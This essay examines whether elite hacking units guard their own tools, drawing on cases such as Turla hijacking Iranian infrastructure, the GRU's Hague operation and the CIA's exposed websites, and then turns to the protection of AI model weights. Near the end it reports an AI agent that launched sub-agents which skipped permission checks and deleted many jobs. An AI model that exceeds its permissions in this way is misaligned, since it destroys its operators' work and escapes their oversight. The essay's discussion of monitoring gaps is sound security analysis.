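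A fair study would choose its organisations before knowing which had suffered a breach, and match them by size, the value of their secrets and how often skilled attackers try to get in. It would also need far more than four organisations. If 30 per cent of offensive units and 15 per cent of defensive companies lost important secrets in a decade, a study would need nearly 120 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. There may not be 120 offensive units that would admit they exist, and even fewer are likely to report their losses.

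A cheaper test would have the same red team attack a few organisations of each kind, once as an outsider and once with an ordinary employee's account, and compare how quickly each organisation detects the attacks. The second attack would matter more to an offensive unit, but the security companies' breaches provide almost no evidence of how quickly those companies would detect it.

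## Can elite units see rivals inside their own operations?

At least three of the four security companies noticed their own intruders. Offensive units ought to be good at this too, because their hackers know how people hide in a network. But these units have more places to watch. Besides the computers in its own building, a unit has command servers, which it often rents abroad under a false name and uses to control implants and collect stolen files. A rival who gets into a command server can watch the unit at work and read the stolen files.

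### Spies who watch other spies

In the summer of 2014 a hacker from the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, broke into the network of a university building beside Red Square in Moscow. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, the building housed Cozy Bear, a Russian group that British, American and Israeli specialists had been hunting for years. About ten people usually worked there. The Dutch also hacked a security camera in the corridor and compared its pictures of everyone who entered against photos of known Russian spies. They concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, ran the group.

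That November the Dutch warned the Americans that Cozy Bear was breaking into the State Department's unclassified network. For 24 hours the Russians tried to reach their malware through one command server after another, and the Americans kept cutting them off because the Dutch had told them where the servers were. This should have made the Russians suspicious, but the Dutch were still watching the next year when the group attacked the Democratic Party. The Dutch access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years.

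The story comes from six anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the AIVD declined to comment. Nobody has said publicly whether the Russians found the Dutch or shut them out by accident, for example by installing a new firewall. If the story is true, a lack of skill can't explain the Russians' failure, since the United States later blamed the same group, Cozy Bear, for the SolarWinds campaign. Satter and Corder reported for the Associated Press that the Dutch caught the hackers on camera.

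American officials then exposed the Dutch secret by telling reporters that a "western ally" had helped them, and the AIVD became more cautious about sharing intelligence.

Turla, a group that American officials attribute to Russia's security service, the FSB, often breaks into other hackers' operations. In October 2019 Britain (NCSC, *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims*, 2019) and the United States (NSA, 2019) described how it had done this to Iranian hackers. According to the NSA, Turla put its own implants on machines that the Iranians used to run their operations. It took records of their keystrokes, lists of their current victims, passwords, and the code it needed to build one of their implants.

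Turla tested the Iranian tools on victims it already controlled before using them on new ones. It also searched the internet for an Iranian back door, and one log of the search covered more than 3,500 addresses. The back door obeyed only commands encrypted with the right key, but Turla had the key. The NSA judged that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware" of what Turla was doing with their implants.

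British analysts had published two warnings about these implants as tools that Turla used before further work showed that they were very likely Iranian. Using another group's tools appeals to Turla partly because investigators who find the break-in may blame someone else. Western agencies also spy on other hackers, as the NSA did with BYZANTINE CANDOR. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) says GCHQ declined to comment on Western operations.

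Turla later did much the same to a Pakistani group. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, found Turla inside 33 of the Pakistani group's command servers. Turla was in contact with one of them from December 2022 to October 2024.

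In Afghanistan, Turla used the Pakistani implants to install its own in the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate. In India, it mostly accessed the servers where the Pakistanis kept files they had stolen from military and defence institutions, so it did not need to steal those files from the institutions itself. It also installed a program on the command servers that recorded anything copied to the clipboard, which can capture passwords that users copy and paste.

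Turla apparently reached the operators' own computers as well. On 4 May 2023, someone at a Pakistani internet address logged in to one of the operators' command servers. The same address was also connected to a Turla server for about two hours that morning. Black Lotus Labs suspects that Turla had moved from the command server to the operator's workstation by using the trust between them.

### Why hackers miss their own intruders

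The way hackers work is partly to blame. Black Lotus Labs argues that hackers' computers are unusually exposed because they can't safely run modern security products, which may send unfamiliar files back to the manufacturer. NSA tools apparently leaked from Nghia Pho's home computer this way. Hackers also routinely delete logs so that investigators can't follow them, which destroys evidence they would need to find an intruder in their own operations.

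This is a more direct form of crowding out than a shortage of time or status, because a habit that protects the operation from investigators also helps a rival hide there. A unit could partly avoid this by copying its logs to its own systems before deleting them, or by writing monitoring software that reports only to the unit. Both take work that the unit would have to repeat for every batch of rented servers.

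Attackers sometimes look for rivals, but on their targets' machines. On his blog, CyberSecPolitics, Dave Aitel, the champion of "unbeatable offense", ranks the ways to spy on a hacking group from easiest to hardest. The easiest is to break into the group's targets and steal the tools it has left there, which he says is one purpose of sigs.py, a script among the leaked NSA tools. Next come the group's command servers, then the analysts who read the stolen files and might open a booby-trapped document, and finally the hackers' own machines. The Dutch in Moscow and Turla in Pakistan seem to have reached the hackers' own machines.

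Outsiders could also see some of Turla's activity. Turla left the log of its search for Iranian back doors on a victim's computer, where investigators recovered it. Two American companies watched Turla while it spied on the Pakistanis. It changed some of its servers in 2024 but kept using at least one address from the year before, which made it easier to follow. Microsoft adds that a group using another group's access is also vulnerable to that group's carelessness, since an alarm set off by the original group's tools may expose the newcomer.

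These cases support only the narrow conclusion that offensive skill let the Dutch and Turla break into other skilled groups' operations but didn't reliably help those groups detect the intrusions. Kaspersky, whose business is detection, took at least several months to find its own intruder, so some delay is normal even for specialists. But Kaspersky did find it, and there is no public sign that the Iranians or the Pakistanis found theirs before outsiders announced it.

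### Losing a tool by using it

A rival can also obtain a tool by being targeted with it, however well the unit that made it guards its own systems. An exploit that works over a network is a series of messages, so a target who records all incoming traffic will have a copy. An exploit that runs on the target's machine is a program that must be there at least briefly, and the target may be able to copy it.

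Symantec's *Buckeye* describes what was probably such a case. On 31 March 2016, a Chinese group called Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA back door, and an hour later attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers didn't release DoublePulsar until April 2017.

Symantec thought Buckeye might have built its version from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. The company considered it less likely that the group had found a badly secured NSA server or had help from a rogue insider. Buckeye had a newer variant than the one that leaked, but it never used the program the NSA used to manage such tools, so it probably had only a few pieces. It used its own zero-day for one step of the attack. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* includes Symantec's statement that the company had never before seen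 a group recover unknown tools used against it and turn them on others.

A second, earlier case comes from *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), which compares an exploit used by the Chinese group APT31 with an NSA exploit called EpMe. Both give an intruder who is already inside a Windows computer higher privileges on it. EpMe dates from 2013 at the latest. APT31 copied it in 2014 and used the copy, which the researchers named Jian, from at least 2015.

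The evidence of copying is in details that have nothing to do with the flaw. Jian and EpMe both contain the same two meaningless East Asian characters and give a window the name "h", as NSA exploits had done since 2008. Jian also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code makes sense in EpMe, the NSA's version, because it shared a component with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers apparently left the code in because they didn't fully understand it. They also added a message about an "overflow", which is a different kind of flaw.

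Itkin and Cohen think APT31 had the actual files, and offer three explanations. The NSA may have used EpMe on a Chinese target or on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or APT31 may have broken into NSA infrastructure. Only a break-in would be a failure of self-protection as most people understand it, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Locks, searches and access lists at headquarters don't prevent the first two. A unit can reduce the risk in the field by encrypting its tools and sending the valuable parts only after checking that nobody is watching. APT31 encrypted Jian, its stolen exploit, with a password, but the aerospace company Lockheed Martin still caught it in use and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. The researchers later obtained the password too.

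The other defence is to choose targets carefully, as the NSA did when it rationed its exploits. Imagine a unit that uses an exploit 100 times. Ten of the targets are watchful and have a 5 per cent chance each of capturing it, while the other 90 have a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance that somebody captures the exploit is:

1 − (0.95^10 × 0.999^90) = about 45 per cent

Without the ten watchful targets it would be under 9 per cent. But those ten may include the foreign ministries and rival spies that the unit most wants to reach. An elite unit may therefore lose more tools this way than an ordinary one, because it goes after harder targets. Such losses shouldn't count against the carry-over view, though they make it harder to tell from a stolen tool how well its owner guards the rest.

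### Mistakes that gave units away

Operational security is the daily practice of keeping outsiders from connecting an operation to the people behind it. Each of the following units failed at it in a different way.

*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, traced one of China's busiest hacking groups to Unit 61398, a military unit in Shanghai. Mandiant identified one of the hackers through a nickname, UglyGorilla, and an email address that he reused. In 2004 he used the nickname on a military website to ask a professor whether China had "cyber troops", and in 2007 he signed a piece of malware with it. He used the same email address for the military website, a web domain from which the group ran attacks, and a hacking forum. The forum's user records, which leaked in 2011, showed that he had joined from one of the group's Shanghai networks. On another site he gave his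 name as Wang Dong.

A colleague called DOTA registered email accounts with a Shanghai mobile number. He often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant read as shorthand for the 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, so the hackers found it easiest to log in to those sites from the foreign servers they used for attacks. Mandiant saw the hackers connect to those servers 1,905 times in two years and published videos of them at work.

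After Mandiant exposed it, the group lost its anonymity and much of its equipment. Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical signs that other organisations could use to recognise it, and in 2014 the United States charged Wang Dong. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) says that the company weighed the benefit of publishing against the risk of losing much of its ability to watch the group.

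**Careless fieldwork.** When the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, can't break into a network from a distance, it sometimes sends a team to attack the Wi-Fi from nearby. In April 2018 four officers flew to the Netherlands to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague this way. TheJournal.ie reports that Dutch agents watched them scout the area in a hired Citroën. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* says Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April, with British help.

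The officers were carrying a receipt for a taxi from a GRU base to the airport, and some of their phones had first connected near the agency's headquarters. According to the Small Wars Journal, investigators assumed the names in their passports were aliases, but the names were real. Two of the passports had consecutive numbers. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) followed up the disclosure and found 305 people whose cars were registered at the address of a GRU unit. One suggested reason is that traffic police left such cars alone.

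The officers' worst mistake was abandoning their Wi-Fi equipment in the boot of their hired car. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence* says that the equipment still held data from earlier operations. One record placed it at a hotel in Switzerland in 2016, on the dates when hackers broke into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official. Another placed it in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The GRU therefore exposed at least two past operations, along with the one in The Hague and a planned trip to a Swiss chemical laboratory. The United States charged seven officers. Lawfare's *Takeaways From the Latest Russian Hacking Indictment* notes that prosecutors had already charged three of them over the 2016 election.

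**An exposed server.** In 2020 IBM's security researchers found about 40 gigabytes of files on a server that an Iranian group had left open to the internet. The files included almost five hours of training videos in which an operator showed how to take the data from hacked email accounts. Some belonged to members of the American and Greek navies. IBM learned from the videos whom the group was targeting and how it worked, including that the operator moved on when an account required a second proof of identity. The exposure seems to have done the group little lasting harm. A year later IBM reported that the group was still active and still making mistakes of this kind.

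In August 2025 two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg published an article in the hacker magazine Phrack about a man whose workstation and rented server they had hacked. They said he worked for Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, though some analysts later thought he was Chinese. The files they took included his tools, his passwords, records of attacks on South Korea's military counter-intelligence agency, and the source code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email system. The leak exposed both what he had stolen and how he worked, which showed his victims what to repair. As far as anyone knows, he didn't notice the intruders until they had taken the files.

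The CIA's mistake did the most damage. Until about 2013, it communicated with some of its foreign informants through websites that looked like amateur pages about sport, news or the weather. An informant typed a password into the search box to open a hidden messaging system. Reuters reported in 2022 that the pages' code, which any visitor could read, revealed the hidden system, and that the CIA had put many of the sites at consecutive internet addresses. Anyone who found one site could look for others at neighboring addresses. Citizen Lab started from a single site and identified 885.

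Iran apparently did something similar more than a decade earlier. Yahoo News reported in 2018, citing former officials, that the failure spread from Iran to China, where more than two dozen CIA sources died in 2011 and 2012. It also reported that a contractor, John Reidy, had warned of problems with the system in 2008 and later lost his job. His warning fits the authority view, because he could see the danger but had no power to switch the system off. The case also fits the point about who is harmed by a leak, since the informants had no say in how the CIA built the websites.

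### Were these units elite, and did they care?

Some of these hackers weren't elite. Mandiant called APT1 one of the most prolific groups because of how much it stole, and described its hackers' operational security as poor. At least one of them could write code for the Windows kernel, but most of the group's success came from persistence. The Iranian operator in IBM's videos was mainly logging in to other people's email. Their mistakes are some evidence about large hacking operations but little evidence about excellent ones. Cozy Bear, Turla and the CIA are better tests because few people doubt their abilities.

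Size alone may explain many of the lapses. Securosis' *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open* argues that no group has perfect operational security once many people are involved. One hacker who checks Facebook from the wrong machine can expose the group, even if everyone else is careful.

A unit may also decide that being careful isn't worth the delay. APT1 broke into at least 141 organisations in about seven years, or about 20 a year, and stayed in each for an average of 356 days. If stricter habits had halved its pace, it would have needed 14 years to do as much. Mandiant hoped only to make the group's work harder for a while by exposing it. Aitel thinks that hackers whose tools become public switch to backups or spend a few months rewriting the exposed ones, and that the new versions are better and harder to track. For a government that wanted a lot of foreign technology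 quickly, working fast may have been worth the risk of exposure.

The GRU may have reasoned similarly. Its travelling officers had already succeeded in Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne, and although the United States indicted them, it can't try them while they stay in Russia. But a unit that accepts the risk of exposure still doesn't need to keep a taxi receipt or carry records of old operations to a new one. Wiping the equipment would have taken little time and protected two secrets. Cheap, similar websites were presumably quicker for the CIA to build than hundreds of different ones, but it can't have considered the deaths of its informants acceptable.

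These units' skill enabled them to hide from their victims. A company that APT1 had broken into usually saw only its own intrusion, and often not even that. Mandiant could compare intrusions at nearly 150 organisations and match a nickname or phone number that meant nothing at one with evidence from another. The CIA's websites likewise looked harmless individually but were identifiable as a group. An attacker learns from each target whether the target has noticed the intrusion, but gets no such signal from an investigator quietly collecting evidence or a rival reading the attacker's own files.

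## What can public failures prove?

If a unit can't tell that a rival is reading its files, the public won't hear about it either. Any list of known losses is therefore incomplete, and the missing cases probably differ from the ones on the list.

### Thefts nobody hears about

A theft becomes public only if somebody notices it and discloses it. Thieves who post the files online make both happen, but a foreign intelligence service tries to prevent both. The CIA's task force admitted that the agency might have missed a theft by such a service.

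A unit that learns of thefts mainly through publication will also get a skewed picture of the threat. It finds out about thieves who want attention, and sees only the files they choose to release. It may then plan its security around those thieves and overlook the ones who keep the tools secret so they can use or sell them.

Owners who do notice a theft may also keep quiet. In 1943 the US Army's code-breakers, forerunners of the NSA, began what Benson's *The Venona Story* calls a "small, very secret program" to read Soviet diplomatic cables. Many of the cables turned out to be from spies. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) reports that they revealed 349 Americans and US residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Officials could identify fewer than half of these people, and the code-breakers read only a fraction of the cables.

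The secret cables pointed to five Soviet sources inside the atomic bomb project. The public knew of only two of them when Julius Rosenberg stood trial for spying. One of the other three, the physicist Theodore Hall, escaped prosecution because the only direct evidence against him was in the cables. There may also have been spies whom the cables didn't mention.

The same gap makes it impossible to calculate a theft rate from public reports. Imagine 100 offensive units, ten of which are publicly known to have lost their tools. If every theft becomes known, the true rate is 10 per cent. If the public learns of only one theft in four, the true rate is 40 per cent:

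100 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 10

Assuming that one in four thefts becomes public isn't especially pessimistic. It would follow if owners noticed half of all thefts and half of those became public, though we couldn't tell from news coverage whether the assumption was right.

### Why famous failures look typical

Publicity biases the picture in the other direction, making failures seem more common than they are. People argue from the cases they remember, and a unit that keeps its tools safe for another year doesn't make the news. Someone who can name six disasters and no successes will easily conclude that most elite hackers lose their tools.

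Some organisations are also overrepresented among publicly known failures because their governments disclose more. The United States tries its leakers in open court, audits its agencies and eventually publishes some of the findings. Outsiders know about the NSA's unlocked server racks because Congress asked for an audit. The GRU's racks may be in a worse state, but no Russian auditor will publish a report on them.

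We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. If the true rate were 40 per cent, a careful person who counted only public cases would estimate 10 per cent, and someone who relied on remembered headlines might estimate 80 per cent.

### Who noticed, and how late

The table below lists the main thefts covered so far from an owner's staff or systems. It leaves out tools that rivals probably captured in use, because outsiders don't know when the owners found out. The lag starts at the beginning of the theft or break-in.

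| Case | Loss began | Owner learned of it | Revealed by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA (Martin) | Late 1990s | August 2016 | Third party, reportedly | More than 16 years |
| NSA (Pho) | 2010 | 2015 | Third party, reportedly | About 5 years |
| NSA (Snowden) | August 2012 | June 2013 | Publication | About 10 months |
| NSA (Shadow Brokers) | Unknown | August 2016 | Publication | Unknown |
| NSA (Winner) | May 2017 | Within weeks | Third party | Weeks |
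| CIA (Schulte) | April 2016 | March 2017 | Publication | 321 days |
| Gamma | Unknown | August 2014 | Publication, apparently | Unknown |
| Hacking Team | May 2015 | July 2015 | Publication | 44 days |
| NSO (alleged) | 2018 | 2018 | Third party | Unknown |
| Trenchant | April 2022 | October 2024 | Third party | 30 months |
| RSA | Early 2011 | By March 2011 | Owner | Unclear |
| Kaspersky | By November 2014 | Early spring 2015 | Owner | Probably 3–4 months or more |
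| FireEye | 2020 | By December 2020 | Owner | Probably months |
| F5 | Late 2023 | August 2025 | Not disclosed | About 20 months |

The owner does not appear to have noticed the theft first in any of the ten cases at spy agencies and intrusion vendors. This looks poor compared with the breaches Mandiant investigated in 2025. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in 14 per cent. If offensive organisations noticed thefts first as often as Mandiant's clients, the chance that none of the ten would notice first would be 0.48^10, or less than one in a thousand.

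But an agency that catches an employee copying exploits can dismiss that person and say nothing. Such successes would never appear in the table, whereas Mandiant can count breaches that its clients never announce. The ten cases also aren't independent, because five come from one agency and the same persona claimed the attacks on Gamma and Hacking Team.

The table does show that thefts from elite organisations can go unnoticed for a long time. Among the seven offensive cases where the time to discovery is known, the median is the CIA's 321 days. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies. The IT workers are a closer comparison for an agency's insiders because both have legitimate accounts.

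Both medians leave out thefts that nobody has discovered yet. A 2020 theft that takes ten years to discover can't appear in any table before 2030, so lists of recent thefts make detection look faster than it is.

### How fast secrets leak

Another approach is to estimate how quickly secrets escape from the number of people who know them. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried this in order to show that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. His formula resembles the earlier one for access to a tool library. If N people share a secret for t years and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, the chance that it gets out is:

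L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. They were the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. On that assumption, p was at least about four in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, but 245 in a million for the FBI case.

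If 200 people have access to a library for five years, the chance of exposure is 0.4 per cent using the lower figure and 21 per cent using the higher one. A unit cannot tell from such a wide range whether it has a problem.

The lower figure also depends on a high headcount. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher. He chose large numbers deliberately to show that big conspiracies fail even when their members are very good at keeping quiet. That makes sense for his purpose, but not for estimating how likely members of a real unit are to leak.

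A reader commenting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, soon found a mistake in the paper. When the number of conspirators shrank over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equation and kept his conclusions, which relied on groups of constant size. Another commenter objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one estimate was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

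The most important criticism here, from Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), is that a leak rate calculated from exposed secrets may be too high, because nobody can identify the secrets that are still perfectly kept, however many there are. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks his cautious assumptions more than make up for it. Hagen also points out that the three cases have little in common, and that the Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals.

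An older approach has the same weakness. *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to American secrecy rules, treats the chance that a spy passes on a secret as proportional to the number of people who know it. It suggests estimating each person's risk from the number of cleared Americans who have sent secrets to an adversary in recent years. But officials can count only the spies they know about, so the estimate is a lower limit on the risk.

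The guide adds that careless talk among colleagues may grow with the square of the number of people who share a secret, because any two of them can discuss it. On that reasoning, a secret shared by 200 people instead of 20 would be about ten times as exposed to spies but about 100 times as exposed to eavesdroppers.

The assumption of a constant risk per person is doubtful. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's view that people defect when they stand to gain a lot and lose little. Exploits have a market price, unlike most embarrassing secrets, and a thief who sells an exploit has good reason to stay quiet afterwards. The group of buyers may also be small. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, concludes that arguments about people's tendency to leak can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. A broker and a few customers would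 fit that description.

### How long secrets last

Experts have disagreed for decades about how long secrets last. A panel of American scientists, the Defense Science Board (1970), guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. For vital information, it advised against relying on more than one year. It noted how quickly the Soviet Union had learned of the wartime atomic project. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, thought it plainly false that secrets never last long. According to *Security Classification of Information*, his example was a method of detecting submarines that the United States had kept secret until it was needed in the Second World War.

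Bush could be right about his example even if the panel is right about the average. If secrets leak at a steady rate and last five years on average, 37 per cent will last longer than five years and 14 per cent longer than ten. The panel also counted rivals' independent discoveries, which no security measure can prevent.

Venona shows that a small programme can stay hidden from the public for decades. According to Haynes and Klehr, even President Truman seems not to have known where Venona's information came from. But a secret kept from the public is not necessarily kept from a rival. Soviet spies were inside the atomic project before most Americans had heard of an atomic bomb.

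This difference makes it harder to claim that agencies are getting worse at keeping secrets. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, by a member of the President's Review Group, argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years now come out much sooner. It gives several plausible reasons, including better detection of intrusions and a workforce less loyal to secret agencies. But it observes that leakers no longer need a newspaper's help to publish, and that Cold War spies passed secrets to the other side rather than to the public. The cluster of disasters since 2013 may therefore partly reflect easier publication rather than more theft.

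### What the true rate would leave out

Even if every theft were known, we would need to compare offensive units with similar organisations that don't attack anyone. Suppose 40 per cent of offensive units lose their tools in a decade. Offensive skill may be helping if 60 per cent of the other organisations lose equally valuable secrets over the same period, but the offensive mission may be doing harm if only 20 per cent do.

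The comparison would also have to account for disclosure laws, which cover few offensive units, and for differences between elite units and ordinary organisations. Elite units hold more valuable secrets, attract stronger attackers and often employ more people with access, so they could lose secrets more often even if they were harder to steal from.

A study shouldn't adjust for all these differences, though. Some, such as which rivals want a unit's exploits, are outside the unit's control, but the unit decides how many people can open its exploit library. If 2,000 people have access when 200 would be enough, adjusting for the number of people would hide one of the unit's worst security decisions. Comparing networks within one agency, as with the CIA's office and mission systems, partly avoids this problem.

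### Which claims survive

None of these problems rescues the claim that excellence at attack guarantees self-protection, since any hidden losses would only add to the counterexamples.

The public record can't show whether elite units are more or less secure than similar organisations, so whether offensive excellence makes self-protection more likely remains open. What auditors and investigators found inside particular agencies can support the crowding-out view, but the number of famous thefts can't.

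The public failures also don't refute the claim that attack skill gives a unit the means to protect itself, and this claim depends less on theft rates. The CIA and the NSA left open weaknesses that their own people understood, as one would expect if they had the means and didn't use them. No unit is publicly known to have lost its tools by a route that its own attackers had already tested, but a unit that had would have little reason to disclose it.

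## AI developers whose researchers also guard the model weights

AI developers have much the same problem as the CIA's tool-builders, although they don't break into foreign networks. The people who improve a model need to copy its weights, change them and run them on many machines, which is also what a thief wants to do. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives a strange answer may load the weights onto a cluster, record what happens inside the model, alter some of the numbers and try again. If someone had to approve every attempt, a morning's work could take a week.

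At an AI developer, security competes with building better models. Few AI researchers are trained hackers, so the developer has to hire people with attack skills or use its own models to probe its systems. The authority view applies almost unchanged, because somebody still needs the power to make researchers wait for security.

### How capable a thief a developer can stop

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published a five-level security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a developer can probably stop from stealing its weights.

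| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers on a top-priority operation |

RAND judged the top level out of reach at the time, and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to get there.

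On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below Rand's security level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the story.

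Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This lack of access is a good reason to doubt the exact score, but it doesn't show that the true level is higher. The NSA, for example, looked more secure from outside than it did to the auditors who walked through its machine rooms. The dispute is only about whether Anthropic has reached level 3, since the company admits that it can't reliably stop a capable state.

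Other developers have made promises that outsiders can't easily check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that every policy it compared commits the developer to protecting more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, recommends RAND level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but this doesn't show how close the company is to that level. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own shortcomings, so most of what follows is about Anthropic, though its rivals may be no better.

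### The thieves Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to its more capable models. (The number has nothing to do with RAND's scale.) Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says these protections should stop most attackers from stealing weights, including criminals and corporate spies. It places three groups out of scope:

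- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new attack methods or by recruiting an employee
- about ten other groups with the resources of a state
- sophisticated insiders

A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. The definition depends only on access, so a careless researcher with the right account would qualify. Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams both had persistent access to the tools they stole, so they would also fall outside Anthropic's commitment. Together, the exclusions cover most of the people known to have taken secrets from elite offensive units.

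Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, days before it first applied the ASL-3 protections. It could do this because it writes its own policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company recommends much stricter security for the industry as a whole, with weights protected from theft even by malicious insiders with high levels of access. RAND's level 3 also includes insiders, which may be one reason the reviewers hesitated to give Anthropic that level.

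An attacker who is out of scope may still face the company's defences, and Anthropic has been open about the gap. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the next edition of the company's report, which repeats the exclusions and adds that no leading developer meets the higher standard. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of getting unrestricted use of its models, such as signing up under a false identity.

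### Ten controls and the thefts they might have stopped

When it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls. Its 2026 reports single out ten, several of which address gaps that thieves used elsewhere.

| Control | What it does | Earlier case it might have hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Slows the copying of large files over the network | Few, since exploits are small |
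| Two-person approval | Makes a second employee approve access to weights | CIA: Schulte restored his own access |
| Approved software only | Stops other programs from running on staff devices | RSA: a malicious attachment |
| Hardware security keys | Prevent logins on fake pages | The email Rob Joyce said he would fall for |
| Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices | FireEye: hackers used an employee's login |
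| Cloud storage limits | Stop staff from writing weights to outside storage | NSA: Pho and Martin kept files at home |
| Hourly logins | End long administrator sessions | CIA: Schulte kept a session open |
| Network segmentation | Separates more and less sensitive systems | Hacking Team: backups on the ordinary network |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and looks for unusual patterns | CIA: Schulte deleted log files |
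| Location checks | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks | CrowdSec: a former employee's account |

The matches are loose, because most of these thefts didn't involve cloud computers. But Schulte would have found it much harder to steal from a network with all ten controls than from the CIA's. Williams would have been harder to stop, because he worked at the office on approved equipment, was authorized to see the exploits, and could read the logs that might have exposed him. Only two-person approval and central monitoring would have hindered him much, and only if someone else ran them.

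Two-person approval depends on the second person paying attention. According to Anthropic's February report, staff who approve commands written by Claude become less careful because nearly all the commands are harmless, and most users let simple commands through automatically. Colleagues who approve one another's requests for weights could easily become careless in the same way. In the earlier example, 200 people have access for five years, each with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a loss. The chance of at least one loss falls only from 63 to 59 per cent if approvers stop one theft in ten, but to 9.5 per cent if they stop nine in ten.

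Monitoring had gaps as well. Before the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave a software agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out through the deletion, which it thinks was a mistake but can't confirm without a record. The NSA was similarly still looking for computers with unmonitored users four years after Edward Snowden's leaks.

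Anthropic has redacted the August report's caveats about six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. The redactions are sensible, since the caveats could show attackers where the controls are weak. Anthropic also redacts its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid helping attackers, but gives all full-time employees the complete version. This lets staff hold the company to its plans, but also tells every potential insider threat something about its defences.

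### A company stops to repair its locks

In April 2026 Anthropic made the kind of effort that the crowding-out view would lead one to think unlikely. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team directed a company-wide programme to harden its defences and could override other work, including research. The company gave three reasons for thinking that its exposure was growing faster than its defences:

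- Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves.
- Its staff were using so many AI agents that the old ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer fitted.
- It was adding new computers faster than a security team of fixed capacity could cover.

Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers moved from training new models to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

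The results also show what the company had put off. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations. These are good measures, but none was a new idea. In a 2023 post, Anthropic had recommended that nobody have persistent access and that everyone ask a colleague for temporary access, giving a reason. It said even young AI companies could manage this. Almost three years later, it was still reducing the number of its own people with standing access.

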